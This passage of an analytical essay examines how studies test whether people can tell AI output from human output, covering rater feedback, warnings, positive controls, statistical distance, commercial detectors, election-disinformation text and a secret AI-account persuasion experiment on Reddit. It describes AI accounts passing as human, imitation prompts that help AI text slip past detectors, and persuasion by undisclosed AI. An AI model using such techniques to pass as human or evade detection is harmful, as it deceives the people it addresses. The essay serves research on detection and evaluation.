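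If the developer has had feedback and the raters have not, the test favours the machine. This imbalance is realistic for phone fraud, since fraudsters learn which calls succeed, while many people never find out that a voice was fake. But it is a poor basis for saying that people cannot tell, because the raters never had the same chance to improve. To support that claim, the developer should settle on the model and prompt first, and the raters should then practise on that system's output. Researchers should report how many prompts and outputs the developer rejected and how much feedback each side received.

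Human writing also changes. Writers might try harder to sound human when they expect suspicion. *Can Humans Detect AI?* tested this with 21 writers, too few to settle the question. People who read and edit a lot of AI prose might instead begin to write like it, which would make detection harder even if the models stayed the same.

A more immediate problem is that AI wrote some supposedly human texts. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites estimates that AI wrote over 5% of recent Wikipedia articles and 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. If AI of the same kind wrote some of a study's "human" texts, measured accuracy moves towards 50%, as it does when some raters guess. For raters with 60% accuracy, the score falls to 59% if AI wrote 10% of the "human" texts, and to 55% if it wrote half of them. During feedback, some raters would also be told they were wrong when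 they were right. Researchers can avoid this by using texts from before language models were common, but raters may recognise these by their age. Having people write new texts under supervision costs more, but shows how people write now.

Because of all these changes, a study should report the version of the model, when the human texts were written, and when the test took place. Clark and colleagues' workers were right 57.9% of the time about texts by GPT-2 but 49.9% of the time about texts by its successor, GPT-3, so untrained people who can detect one model's text may be unable to detect the next model's. Raters can also reverse such a result by learning to detect the text of the same model. Milička and colleagues, for example, would report that in February and March 2025, Czech volunteers with an average age of 24 judged 55% of pairs correctly without feedback and 65% with it, when the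 AI passages came from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

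## What must the test let raters see and do?

Test conditions alone can produce a score near chance. Raters may fail to tell AI output from human output because they do not know that AI may be involved, see a picture for only one second, or have no reason to try, even if they could tell under better conditions. To support the claim that people cannot tell, a study has to warn its raters, give them enough time and material, and choose its AI and human items fairly. It also needs control items to show that these raters would have noticed a difference if there had been one.

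### Warned and unwarned raters

Kober and colleagues (2026) had women chat by text with an AI or a human experimenter. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports that participants who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. There were only 21 participants. Even if all 21 contributed to both figures, the 95% intervals would be about 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%, so the warning's effect could be much smaller than 33 points.

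Warning people that they may be talking to a machine changes what they do during the conversation, because they can look for clues and test their suspicions. If they are first asked about it afterwards, they have to answer from memory.

In everyday life, people usually aren't warned that a message may be AI-generated. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, describes a study in which researchers showed AI-generated messages, such as an apology, to more than 1,300 people in the US. They told one group nothing about the source and told the other groups that the author was a human, an AI or possibly either. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that people given no information assumed a human had written the message and thought well of the sender. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational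 signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of undisclosed AI teammates in live group chats, likewise starts from the idea that people take a fluent partner for human unless something makes them suspicious.

Tests without a warning measure how often people notice AI output unprompted. Suppose one recipient in ten becomes suspicious of an AI message, and suspicious readers recognise 85% of such messages. Then 8.5% of recipients will catch the message. A bank worried about fraud needs this figure, but it does not show that people cannot tell AI messages from human ones, because a warning might raise it to 85%.

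Unprompted accusations are even harder to interpret. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. About 4.4% of the reviews accused the author of using AI. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category.

These percentages don't measure the reviewers' accuracy, because Dibia did not establish who wrote the books. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, while others gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. A book about AI may make readers think of AI authorship, or such books may really contain more AI text. Reviewers may also have suspected AI without mentioning it. If 20% of reviewers were suspicious and a fifth of them said so, the accusation rate would be 4%.

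### Time, length and effort

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 images each, with an average accuracy of 53.76%. Despite the title, this is significantly better than guessing if the sessions are independent, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 56%. Quick answers were close to random, and accuracy rose steadily with viewing time. But people chose how long to look, so those who took longer may simply have been better at the task.

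Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* by randomly varying the viewing time. Visitors to their website judged whether images were real or AI-generated. After the first five images, each one appeared for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit. People recognised 72% of AI images after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. These figures cover only AI images, so the increase shows that people got better at telling the two kinds apart only if their accuracy on real photographs did not fall. With harder images, a ten-point gain could raise a score from near chance to clearly above it.

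Longer material may help for a similar reason. If each sentence from a voice clone contains a faint clue, independent of the clues in other sentences, a listener's d′ grows with the square root of the number of sentences. Lavan and colleagues' listeners had a d′ of 0.10 for single sentences, which would rise to 0.5 after 25 sentences, or about 60% accuracy. The real gain would probably be smaller, because one speaker's sentences share many features, and a listener who misses a clue once may miss it every time.

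The evidence on whether longer conversations help raters is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. They could stop early, so they may have ended games quickly when ELIZA was obvious and continued when they were unsure. In the 15-minute games, which nobody could end early, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy.

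*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit. Interrogators at a New Zealand university exchanged messages with a person and with GPT-4-Turbo, and chose which was the machine when they felt ready. They took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 identified the machine. The researchers suggest that shorter limits may explain why models passed earlier tests.

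Their own data provide little support for this explanation. The few interrogators who decided within five minutes all answered correctly. Game duration did not predict accuracy either, though a single error is too few to reveal much of a relationship. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model than GPT-4.5, and its prompt specified formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. The prompt also included an instruction to delay answers, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the software added a delay, fast replies could have revealed which participant was the machine.

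Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Interrogators took about 24 minutes on average, but only 16 of 37 were right. More time evidently doesn't help if people have no good way to use it. Comparing different tests doesn't isolate the effect of time. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with two-minute chats, players identified chatbots 60% of the time, more often than interrogators identified GPT-4.5 in five minutes.

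Raters also need a reason to make an effort. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, told people judging paintings that their pay would depend on their accuracy. Paying for accuracy should reduce careless guessing, but it cannot help someone who has the wrong idea of what AI output looks like. To measure the effect of this incentive, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of their raters. Jones and Bergen list such incentives among the things future Turing tests could vary.

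The bonus should also reward right answers about human and AI items equally. If it rewards only catching AI, raters will earn most by calling everything AI. In an online study, any bonus gives raters a reason to consult a chatbot.

### Comparing and questioning

Raters may find it easier to identify AI output when they see a human item beside it, as Jones and Bergen expected of their side-by-side Turing tests. Raters who score near chance on single items might therefore still choose correctly between two. Seeing several outputs from the same source might help even more, though that tests whether people can recognise a source, not a single text. People rarely have such comparisons in everyday life, so side-by-side tests are better evidence of whether people can detect AI output than of whether they will notice it.

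In conversation, it also matters whether raters can ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people read transcripts of Turing tests that someone else had conducted, and they judged GPT-4 human more often than they judged real people human. These readers could not follow up on an odd answer, so the result applies to people who come across a conversation online and is weaker evidence about people who take part in one.

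Interrogators who can ask anything may still not ask the most useful questions. In Jones and Bergen's study, they made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried to make the system ignore its instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to be the least useful.

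Unusual questions may have exposed the machine, or skilled interrogators may just have been more likely to ask them. Undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers with all but one style of question, which suggests that the choice of question doesn't explain everything. Researchers could test whether the questions themselves help by assigning question styles to interrogators at random. Until they do, a null result from free conversation applies only to the questions that people usually ask.

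### Which AI outputs and which human texts?

Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. In a second phase, they showed people every image generated from a set of prompts. Selecting images by hand significantly affected how accurately people told AI images from real ones. Hand-picked outputs fairly test what a careful forger could achieve but are a poor guide to what a model usually produces.

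The researchers also left out images that people correctly identified more than 90% of the time, to study ambiguous cases. This removed 68 of the 450 AI images but only 4 of the 149 real photographs. People recognised the remaining AI images 76% of the time. If the removed ones averaged 95%, the figure for all 450 would be about 79%. The difference is small here, but a much lower cutoff could have brought the average close to 50%.

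The choice of human material can raise or lower the score. The task becomes too easy if raters already know the material. Kamali and colleagues let people report that they had seen an image before and excluded those answers. Real photographs accounted for 62% of the excluded answers, and people most often recognised a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. Well-known poems would cause the same problem. A difference in length can also reveal the source. This may have happened when eye specialists compared short human answers with much longer ones from chatbots.

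Weak human texts make it too hard to tell human and AI writing apart. If researchers pay people to write quickly about a dull subject, the results may be as bland as a chatbot's. A rigid format can have a similar effect. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports that 128 medical students and physicians could not identify the origin of multiple-choice questions better than chance. An exam question leaves its writer little freedom, so a person and an AI may produce almost the same thing, which makes the result a poor guide to letters or stories.

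Formatting can reveal the source before anyone has read a sentence. Dibia's reviewers complained of ChatGPT-style layout and pasted exchanges with a chatbot, even in books on other subjects. Unless researchers remove such features, they are partly testing whether people recognise the layout, not just the wording. Removing them makes sense in a study of cheating, because a student can do the same. Showing versions with and without the original formatting to separate groups would reveal how much layout helps people identify the source.

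Researchers also need to check that people wrote the human texts, since any AI writing hidden among them pulls accuracy towards 50%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an estimate that more than half of new books released in 2025 contained AI text, so a random sample of recent books would be a risky source of human writing. Kamali and colleagues confirmed details such as the date, photographer and publisher of their real photographs.

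### Why filtering on null results is unsafe

To study prejudice against AI art, Wang and colleagues wanted AI paintings that people could not recognise as AI. They generated 200 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and matched them with 200 human paintings. Over 240 people then tried to pick the AI painting in each pair they saw, with at least 60 people judging each pair. The researchers dropped every AI painting that people identified significantly more than half the time. From the rest, they chose 94 with a balance of styles and wrote that these had "effectively passed a visual 'Turing test'".

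This filter repeats the mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference, once for each painting. The researchers calculated that 60 raters gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which corresponds to correct identification about 67% of the time. One in five paintings that people could identify that often would therefore pass the filter, as would about two in three of those that people could identify 60% of the time. Showing that the identification rate for a single painting is within five percentage points of chance would take about 860 judgments of that painting.

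Filtering also makes the chosen paintings look harder to identify than they are. Suppose people could identify each of the 200 paintings 58% of the time. Pretest scores would vary by luck, and about three-quarters of the paintings would pass. Those would average only about 55%, because the filter removes the paintings whose raters happened to do best. With new raters, the average would return to 58%. Researchers who need such a set should therefore run an equivalence test on it with new raters. Even a success would apply only to the selected paintings, not to AI paintings in general.

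The filter does much less harm to the main experiments on prejudice. AI made all the paintings in them, and each one was labeled "human" for some participants and "AI" for others, so a visible flaw counted against a painting under both labels.

### Could the test have found a difference?

When a new drug does as well as an established one in a trial, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have made a difference, perhaps because the patients would have recovered anyway or did not take their pills. Drug regulators say a trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Researchers can check this by adding a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a difference, and the similar results for the two drugs are much more informative.

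A study of AI output can include a positive control, an item that capable, attentive raters should recognise as artificial. If raters recognise the control but not a current model's output, inattention is less likely to explain their failure.

Jones and Bergen used the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as their control. Interrogators identified it in 77% of the five-minute games and 83% of the 15-minute games, so they were not all choosing at random. At most about 46% of the five-minute verdicts could have been guesses, assuming that attentive interrogators always recognised ELIZA and the others guessed. With that much guessing, 60% accuracy among attentive interrogators against another system would appear as only about 55% overall. The true share of guesses was probably lower, because some people who judged ELIZA to be human had a reason, such as its rudeness.

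Jones and Bergen conclude that their test was sensitive enough in principle to detect differences between humans and machines. The ELIZA result supports this only for large differences. Accuracy of 77% in a forced choice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, more than three times the margin of 0.3 that the BEAGLE researchers used. An interrogator who can recognise ELIZA may still miss a slight repetitiveness that a more careful person would catch.

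The experiment happened to include a harder control, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without the persona prompt. Undergraduates identified these systems in 73% of games, but Prolific workers did so in only 55%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Yet the same Prolific workers identified ELIZA 73% of the time. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because the students had more in common with their human partners, but it shows that a group can pass the ELIZA check and still fail to recognise systems that another group usually identifies. The 15-minute games used only Prolific workers and had ELIZA as the only control, so we cannot tell whether those interrogators would have noticed a subtler difference.

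A better design would have several controls of increasing difficulty, with at least one close to the equivalence margin. Older models, like those in Jones and Bergen's first Prolific experiment, could supply these. Researchers should measure each control's difficulty in a pilot study, because a system's age does not reliably predict how easily people will recognise it as AI. Interrogators in the later study took ELIZA for the human about as often as they took GPT-4o with the minimal prompt for the human.

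Researchers could also mix human writing with AI text that people are known to recognise. They might replace half the sentences in a human essay with sentences from an old model, then only a quarter, then a tenth. The smallest share that raters can detect shows how subtle a difference they can notice.

Diluting a whole set of items is simpler but checks less. Lavan and colleagues' listeners labelled real recordings human 40 percentage points more often than the voices built from settings. If a researcher makes an "AI" set in which one item in four is such a voice and the rest are secretly real recordings, the expected gap falls to about 10 points and accuracy to 55%. If the analysis misses this difference, the study would probably also miss 55% accuracy on actual AI output. This checks the sample size and the statistics, but not whether raters can hear faint clues, because each artificial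 voice is still easy to recognise.

Each control also needs enough judgments to show that raters beat guessing. If their true accuracy on a control is 58%, about 300 independent judgments give an 80% chance of showing this. If raters fail on a control that the pilot group recognised, a score near chance on the main items is inconclusive.

Controls can also affect answers to the other items. Lavan and colleagues' listeners were more likely to call real speakers human when the synthetic voices were easy to spot. When raters judge single items, it is therefore safer to show the controls in a separate block after the main test, or to give them to a randomly chosen part of the same panel.

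## If people cannot tell, are the outputs the same?

AI output can differ from human output in ways that people miss but software detects. Even if nobody could identify AI texts one at a time, they may be easy to recognise as a set, because models tend to repeat themselves.

### The best possible accuracy

Schnell explains total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two sources differ. Each text that a person or an AI system might produce has a probability under each source. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for every text gives the overlap between the sources, and the distance is 100% minus the overlap. The distance is 0% if every text has the same probability under both sources, and 100% if no text could come from both.

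In this invented example, a person and an AI system answer the same question, and only four replies are possible:

| Reply | Person | AI | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The overlap is 80%, so the distance is 20%. A judge who knew the whole table would choose the likelier source each time: "AI" for A, "human" for C and D, and either for B. The judge is wrong only when a reply comes from the less likely source. In an equal mix, this happens in half the overlap, or 40% of cases, which leaves 60% accuracy. In general:

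best possible accuracy = 50% + ½ × distance

No person or program can exceed this limit with a single reply. Perfect accuracy requires a distance of 100%, which means that no person could have written any of the AI's texts.

In a conversation, the distance also depends on the questions. Schnell points out that each way of questioning produces its own range of possible transcripts, so a skilled interrogator looks for questions that maximize the distance.

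### Why success shows more than failure

If raters are right 60% of the time, the distance must be at least 20%, apart from sampling error. Equivalently, the distance is at least the gap between the percentage of human items and the percentage of AI items that raters label human. In Lavan and colleagues' study, that gap was 40 points for voices built from settings, so the distance between those voices and the real recordings was at least 40%.

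Consistent errors also reveal a distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a limit that, for a forced choice, becomes:

accuracy ≤ 50% + distance − ½ × distance²

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt to be the human 73% of the time. Reversing their verdicts would therefore give 73% accuracy, which means the total variation distance between the model's conversations and real people's was at least about 26%.

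Even if raters cannot tell AI texts from human texts, the distance between the two distributions can be large. Suppose an AI system wrote only texts with an even number of letters. About half of human texts also have an even number, so the distance would be at least 50%. Readers who didn't count letters might still score 50%, but a program that counted them would be right 75% of the time. An equivalence test could show that the readers' accuracy was close to chance, but not that the texts were alike.

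### What machines detect

The most direct comparison between people and machines uses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations, and the judges had to choose the conversation in each pair that had a human partner. The original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is, was right in 89.4%, although it read only the partner's messages. It also classified 77.4% of single transcripts correctly, which implies a distance of at least about 55%.

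The persona prompt lowered interrogators' accuracy from 68.5% to 39.9%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. It also lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that judged the transcripts, from 95.8% to 59.0%. But Opus identified the chatbot ELIZA every time, while GPTZero did so in only 59% of pairs. DetectGPT, an older detector, was right in only 46% of all pairs. One detector's failure therefore limits the distance between AI and human outputs no more than a person's failure does.

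The AI systems in those transcripts were older than the best judges, which may have seen similar output in training. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the detector versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Each model saw five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. It then wrote about the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words.

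| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI missed, plain prompt | AI missed, imitating an author | AI missed, imitating a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% (0 of 495) | 0% (0 of 297) | 10% (30 of 297) | 25% (25 of 99) |
| GPTZero | 0% (0 of 495) | 1% (2 of 297) | 11% (32 of 297) | 24% (24 of 99) |
| Originality.ai | 4% (19 of 495) | 0% (1 of 297) | 18% (53 of 297) | 29% (29 of 99) |

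Pangram caught 90% of the imitations without flagging any human passage, so the distance between the imitations and the human passages was at least about 90%. Imitation worked best for scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 pieces. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, which might help more imitations escape detection.

A detector with no false positives in this test could still falsely accuse some writers. If the 495 passages were independent, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 false accusations in 10,000 human essays. The rate could be even higher because each author supplied five passages.

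*Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 comments that people had sent to the Japanese government with 350 written by seven AI systems. A classifier that used only grammatical words, pairs of word types and phrase patterns was 99.8% accurate. The study also asked 403 people to judge one human comment and one from each AI system. They labelled the human comment as AI 48% of the time and the AI comments as AI 44% of the time. With so few texts, this is weak evidence about people in general. The classifier's accuracy may also depend on the simple prompts used, since it fell to about 90% in the researchers' earlier work when the prompt included an example.

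Classifiers can detect AI output even in very short texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to social media posts. Even after the researchers had tried to make the replies more human-like, trained classifiers distinguished them from human replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Choosing the least detectable of 20 candidates for each reply made the replies harder to identify, but also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written.

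These scores show that two collections of text differ, but not that authorship explains the difference. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages as AI. A simple model using 23 features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, flagged 78.8% of the AI passages and only 2.2% of the human ones. But the human passages were excerpts from published pages and the AI passages were complete compositions, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

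Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, add that researchers have no precise definition of AI-generated text and usually test only what models write for common, direct prompts. A large distance for one prompt does not guarantee a large distance for another. These results also do not show that software beats every human reader, since the experienced editors in Russell and colleagues' study matched the best detector.

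### Why several outputs reveal more than one

In the four-reply example, the AI never gives reply D. This is hard to detect from a single reply, because a person gives D only 10% of the time. But 25 independent replies from a person will include at least one D about 93% of the time. A judge who answers "human" if D appears and "AI" otherwise will be right 55% of the time with one reply and 96% with 25.

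Chakraborty and colleagues show that if two sources differ at all, the distance between a set of texts from one and a set from the other approaches 100% as the number of independent texts in each set grows. If the distance for a single text is δ, the number of texts that guarantees a given accuracy in telling the sources apart grows in proportion to 1/δ². A distance ten times smaller may therefore require a hundred times as many texts. Related texts, such as sentences on the same topic, add less evidence than independent ones.

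Each new text can raise the limit on accuracy, whereas extra raters voting on the same text cannot.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a simple classifier and text from GPT-2. Giving the classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC, a score equivalent to forced-choice accuracy, from 73% to 97%. If the evidence in each text were independent and normally distributed, two texts would raise it to only about 81%. The researchers built the pairs by recombining their texts, so the same text may have appeared in both training and test pairs, which would inflate the result.

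*Just Be Human* (2026) applies the idea to catching language models that pose as people. A respondent answers a series of questions from research on cognitive biases, and a classifier judges the answers together, so no single answer has to look suspicious. The method requires knowing that the answers share a source. A social media platform knows this about posts from one account, unless a person and an AI share it, but a teacher with one essay has no set to examine.

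### When each text looks human but the set does not

Suppose an AI system has memorised 20 good human poems and returns one at random each time. Raters who see one poem each can only guess, because a person wrote every poem. But people hardly ever write those particular poems, so the distance between the system's output and human poetry is almost 100%. Anyone who asked the system for ten poems would see a repeat more than 90% of the time.

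*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses a similar example to argue that human judges miss a lack of variety. It proposes a score called HUSE, which is based on how typical each sentence seems to people, averaged over 20 online workers, and how probable the sentence is under the AI model, adjusted for length. A classifier uses both numbers to guess whether a person or the model wrote the sentence, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier is guessing, and 0 means it is always right.

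The model's own probabilities reveal sentences that people write but the model would not. One human-written headline in the study was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The model was very unlikely to use "front office" for a team's president and manager, which a person could not know from reading the headline alone.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested a model that turned news stories into headlines. With the model at its ordinary settings, a classifier that used only people's ratings was right about 71% of the time when telling its headlines from human ones. Making the model favour more probable words produced more polished but less varied headlines. The ratings-only classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing, but the accuracy of a classifier that also used the model's probabilities rose from about 74% to 87%. The change that made single headlines seem more human also made the model's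 output easier to identify. In a similar test on short online dialogue, with the model again favouring more probable words, accuracy was 54% using ratings alone and about 76% using ratings and probabilities.

A low HUSE score proves that a model's output differs from human writing, but a high score does not prove that the two are the same, because another classifier might use clues that HUSE ignores. The method also requires the model's probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it if the model's maker keeps those private.

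Newer evidence suggests that models lack variety, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models the same 100 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They then measured how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, and two models from the same family produced an identical motto for a social media page.

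In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar people's responses would be. Answers to the same question share a topic and format, so they resemble each other even when their ideas differ. In the original data, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity score above 0.8. The share among all pairs was two to three times as high, so some of the sameness remained, but less than Jiang and colleagues implied.

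The lack of a human comparison matters most for the best-known example. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have long used this metaphor too. Someone who labelled every river metaphor "AI" and every other metaphor "human" would be right about 75% of the time if 30% of people would choose a river, but would do no better than guessing if 80% would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

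Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that they found models' answers to standard creativity tasks substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. This is better evidence that sameness can separate AI output from human output, at least for such tasks. How similar the outputs are also depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery.

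A study cannot detect this kind of sameness among a model's outputs if its raters see only single, unrelated items. Researchers could instead show raters ten answers to one question, either from ten people or from ten separate runs of a model, and ask whether people or a model wrote them.

### What each kind of evidence permits

The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
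|---|---|
| These raters did not tell | An equivalence test on their accuracy, for the outputs and conditions in the study |
| People cannot tell | The same result from the most capable raters, after practice with feedback and under good conditions |
| No known method can tell | The same result from several current detectors and from classifiers trained on this system's output, with sets of texts as well as single texts |
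| The distributions match | Proof from how the system works that it produces every output as often as people do |

A claim that no known method can tell AI output from human output also needs a date, because a new detector could disprove it. GPTZero has already disproved it for the conversations in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, even though many interrogators failed to tell the AI from the human.

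Experiments alone cannot show that the distributions of AI and human output match, since any set of tests might miss a difference. We could conclude that they match if a system drew its texts at random from the same collection of human texts that researchers used for comparison. For a language model that writes new text, a proof would require the probability of every text that people might write, which nobody knows.

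## Which safety and capability claims rest on such results, and do they hold?

Three common claims rest on findings of no difference: that AI text passes as human, that AI is no more persuasive than people, and that simulated users can replace real ones. Many such claims hold only in a weaker form than first stated, and newer experiments have overturned some. The harm a wrong claim does depends on how people use it.

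A small or careless study tends to find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. If researchers cite such a study to warn that a model passes as human, they overstate a danger, which leads to unnecessary safeguards and some misplaced distrust of real people. If a company cites one to reassure the public that its model is no more persuasive than a person, it may hide a danger. If developers cite one to justify replacing real users with simulated ones, the differences that the study missed will affect every later test.

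These claims also need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What the data must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "The model passes as human" | Accuracy clearly above chance |
| Reassurance | "AI is no more persuasive than people" | A sizeable advantage for AI |
| Substitution | "Simulated users can stand in for real ones" | Any difference, in either direction, that would change later results |

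A warning or a reassurance needs only one of the two one-sided tests in TOST, so supporting it takes less data than showing equivalence. If raters are guessing, a study needs about 620 independent judgments to show that accuracy is below 55%, and about 860 to show that it is between 45% and 55%. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the Turing test easily supports a warning.

### Election disinformation

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They asked each model to write the short news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies that a disinformation campaign would need. The campaigns either accused a member of parliament of misusing funds or gave a false date for a local election. Another research team wrote human versions. In 2024,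 2,340 UK adults each labelled 60 texts by one model and 60 by people.

For nine of the 13 models, raters labelled more than half of the AI texts human. Williams and colleagues concluded that most of the models write content that people cannot discern from human writing. But these rates need to be compared with how often raters labelled human texts human. Only Llama 3 (62%) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%) had higher rates than the human texts beside them. For the other seven models, raters labelled the human texts human at least as often as the AI texts, so they may have told the two sources apart to some degree. With Llama 3 and Gemini, raters mistook AI texts for human more often than they recognised human texts, which is not the same as seeing no difference.

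Williams and colleagues show the human rates only in charts and report no equivalence test, although their study was probably large enough for one. For each model, 180 raters made 21,600 judgments on 360 texts. If raters and texts vary as much as in the planning examples for sample size, the standard error of accuracy is about 1.2 points, which is small enough to test for equivalence within a margin of five points. The real error is probably larger, because the texts came from only 12 prompts and a single team wrote all the human ones. The researchers have published their data, so someone could still run the test.

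The averages also combine quite different results. Llama 3 and Gemini beat the human texts in both experiments about the member of parliament, but not in the one about the election date. All the raters in that experiment lived in London, so local detail may have been harder to fake. Llama 2 and Gemma sometimes refused to write, and raters could easily recognise a refusal as AI. Without the refusals, which a real campaign would discard, both models would have been among the highest scorers.

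The practical warning still holds. These raters knew that some texts came from AI, and they saw 15 answers by the same model to each prompt, so they could notice repetition. Models whose answers resembled each other more tended to fool fewer people. Someone scrolling past a single post has neither advantage. A campaign also doesn't need every post to pass, since the texts cost almost nothing. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial content service and about 30 cents from Gemini. Their results support calling the texts cheap and often convincing, but not "indiscernible."

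### Silence on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts and that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers take this as confirmation that AI content is hard to distinguish from human content, and as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

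Zero complaints does not mean that the true complaint rate is zero. Suppose each of *n* independent comments has the same probability *p* of drawing a complaint. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

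The upper limit depends on whether comments, posts or accounts are treated as independent. The Decoder reports 1,783 AI comments, which gives a limit of about 0.17%, or one complaint in 600 comments. Using the 1,061 posts instead gives about 0.28%. But the comments came from just 34 accounts, and a reader who exposed one account would have exposed all its comments. If accounts are the independent unit, the limit is about 9%.

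All three limits apply to public complaints, and a reader can suspect AI without complaining. The forum's rules may have led suspicious members to stay silent or to tell the moderators privately. In their announcement of the experiment, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators expected members to wonder how to discuss fake AI accounts without breaking Rule 3, and they lifted the restriction for that one discussion.

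Suppose one person reads each comment closely, and 2% of those who suspect AI would complain. With a complaint rate of up to 0.17%, readers could then have suspected more than 8% of the comments. If nobody would complain, the lack of complaints doesn't limit how many comments readers could have suspected.

The experiment also had no baseline for the lack of accusations. Under such a rule, human commenters probably drew few accusations too, and if neither group drew any, that would not show whether readers could tell them apart. The researchers could have included a few crude bots as a positive control. If those had also drawn no accusations, the researchers would have known that the silence was uninformative.

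Some of the comments may have had no readers. According to a 404 Media article that Administrata reposted, Reddit's spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, which means hiding an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. This casts some doubt on the idea that the accounts blended in, but it doesn't prove that Reddit detected AI text, because the filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to their writing.

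The abstract contains stronger evidence on persuasion. Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. AI comments earned one 17% of the time with a general prompt and 18% when the model also had personal details about the poster, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478. If these were evenly divided among the experiment's three versions, about 70 earned a delta. Counting every deleted post as a failure would still give an overall rate of about 7%, more than twice the human rate.

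The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, because one model wrote 16 replies to each post and another chose the best, while the human figure covers every direct reply, even hasty ones. The university said it will not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### How persuasion "parity" ended

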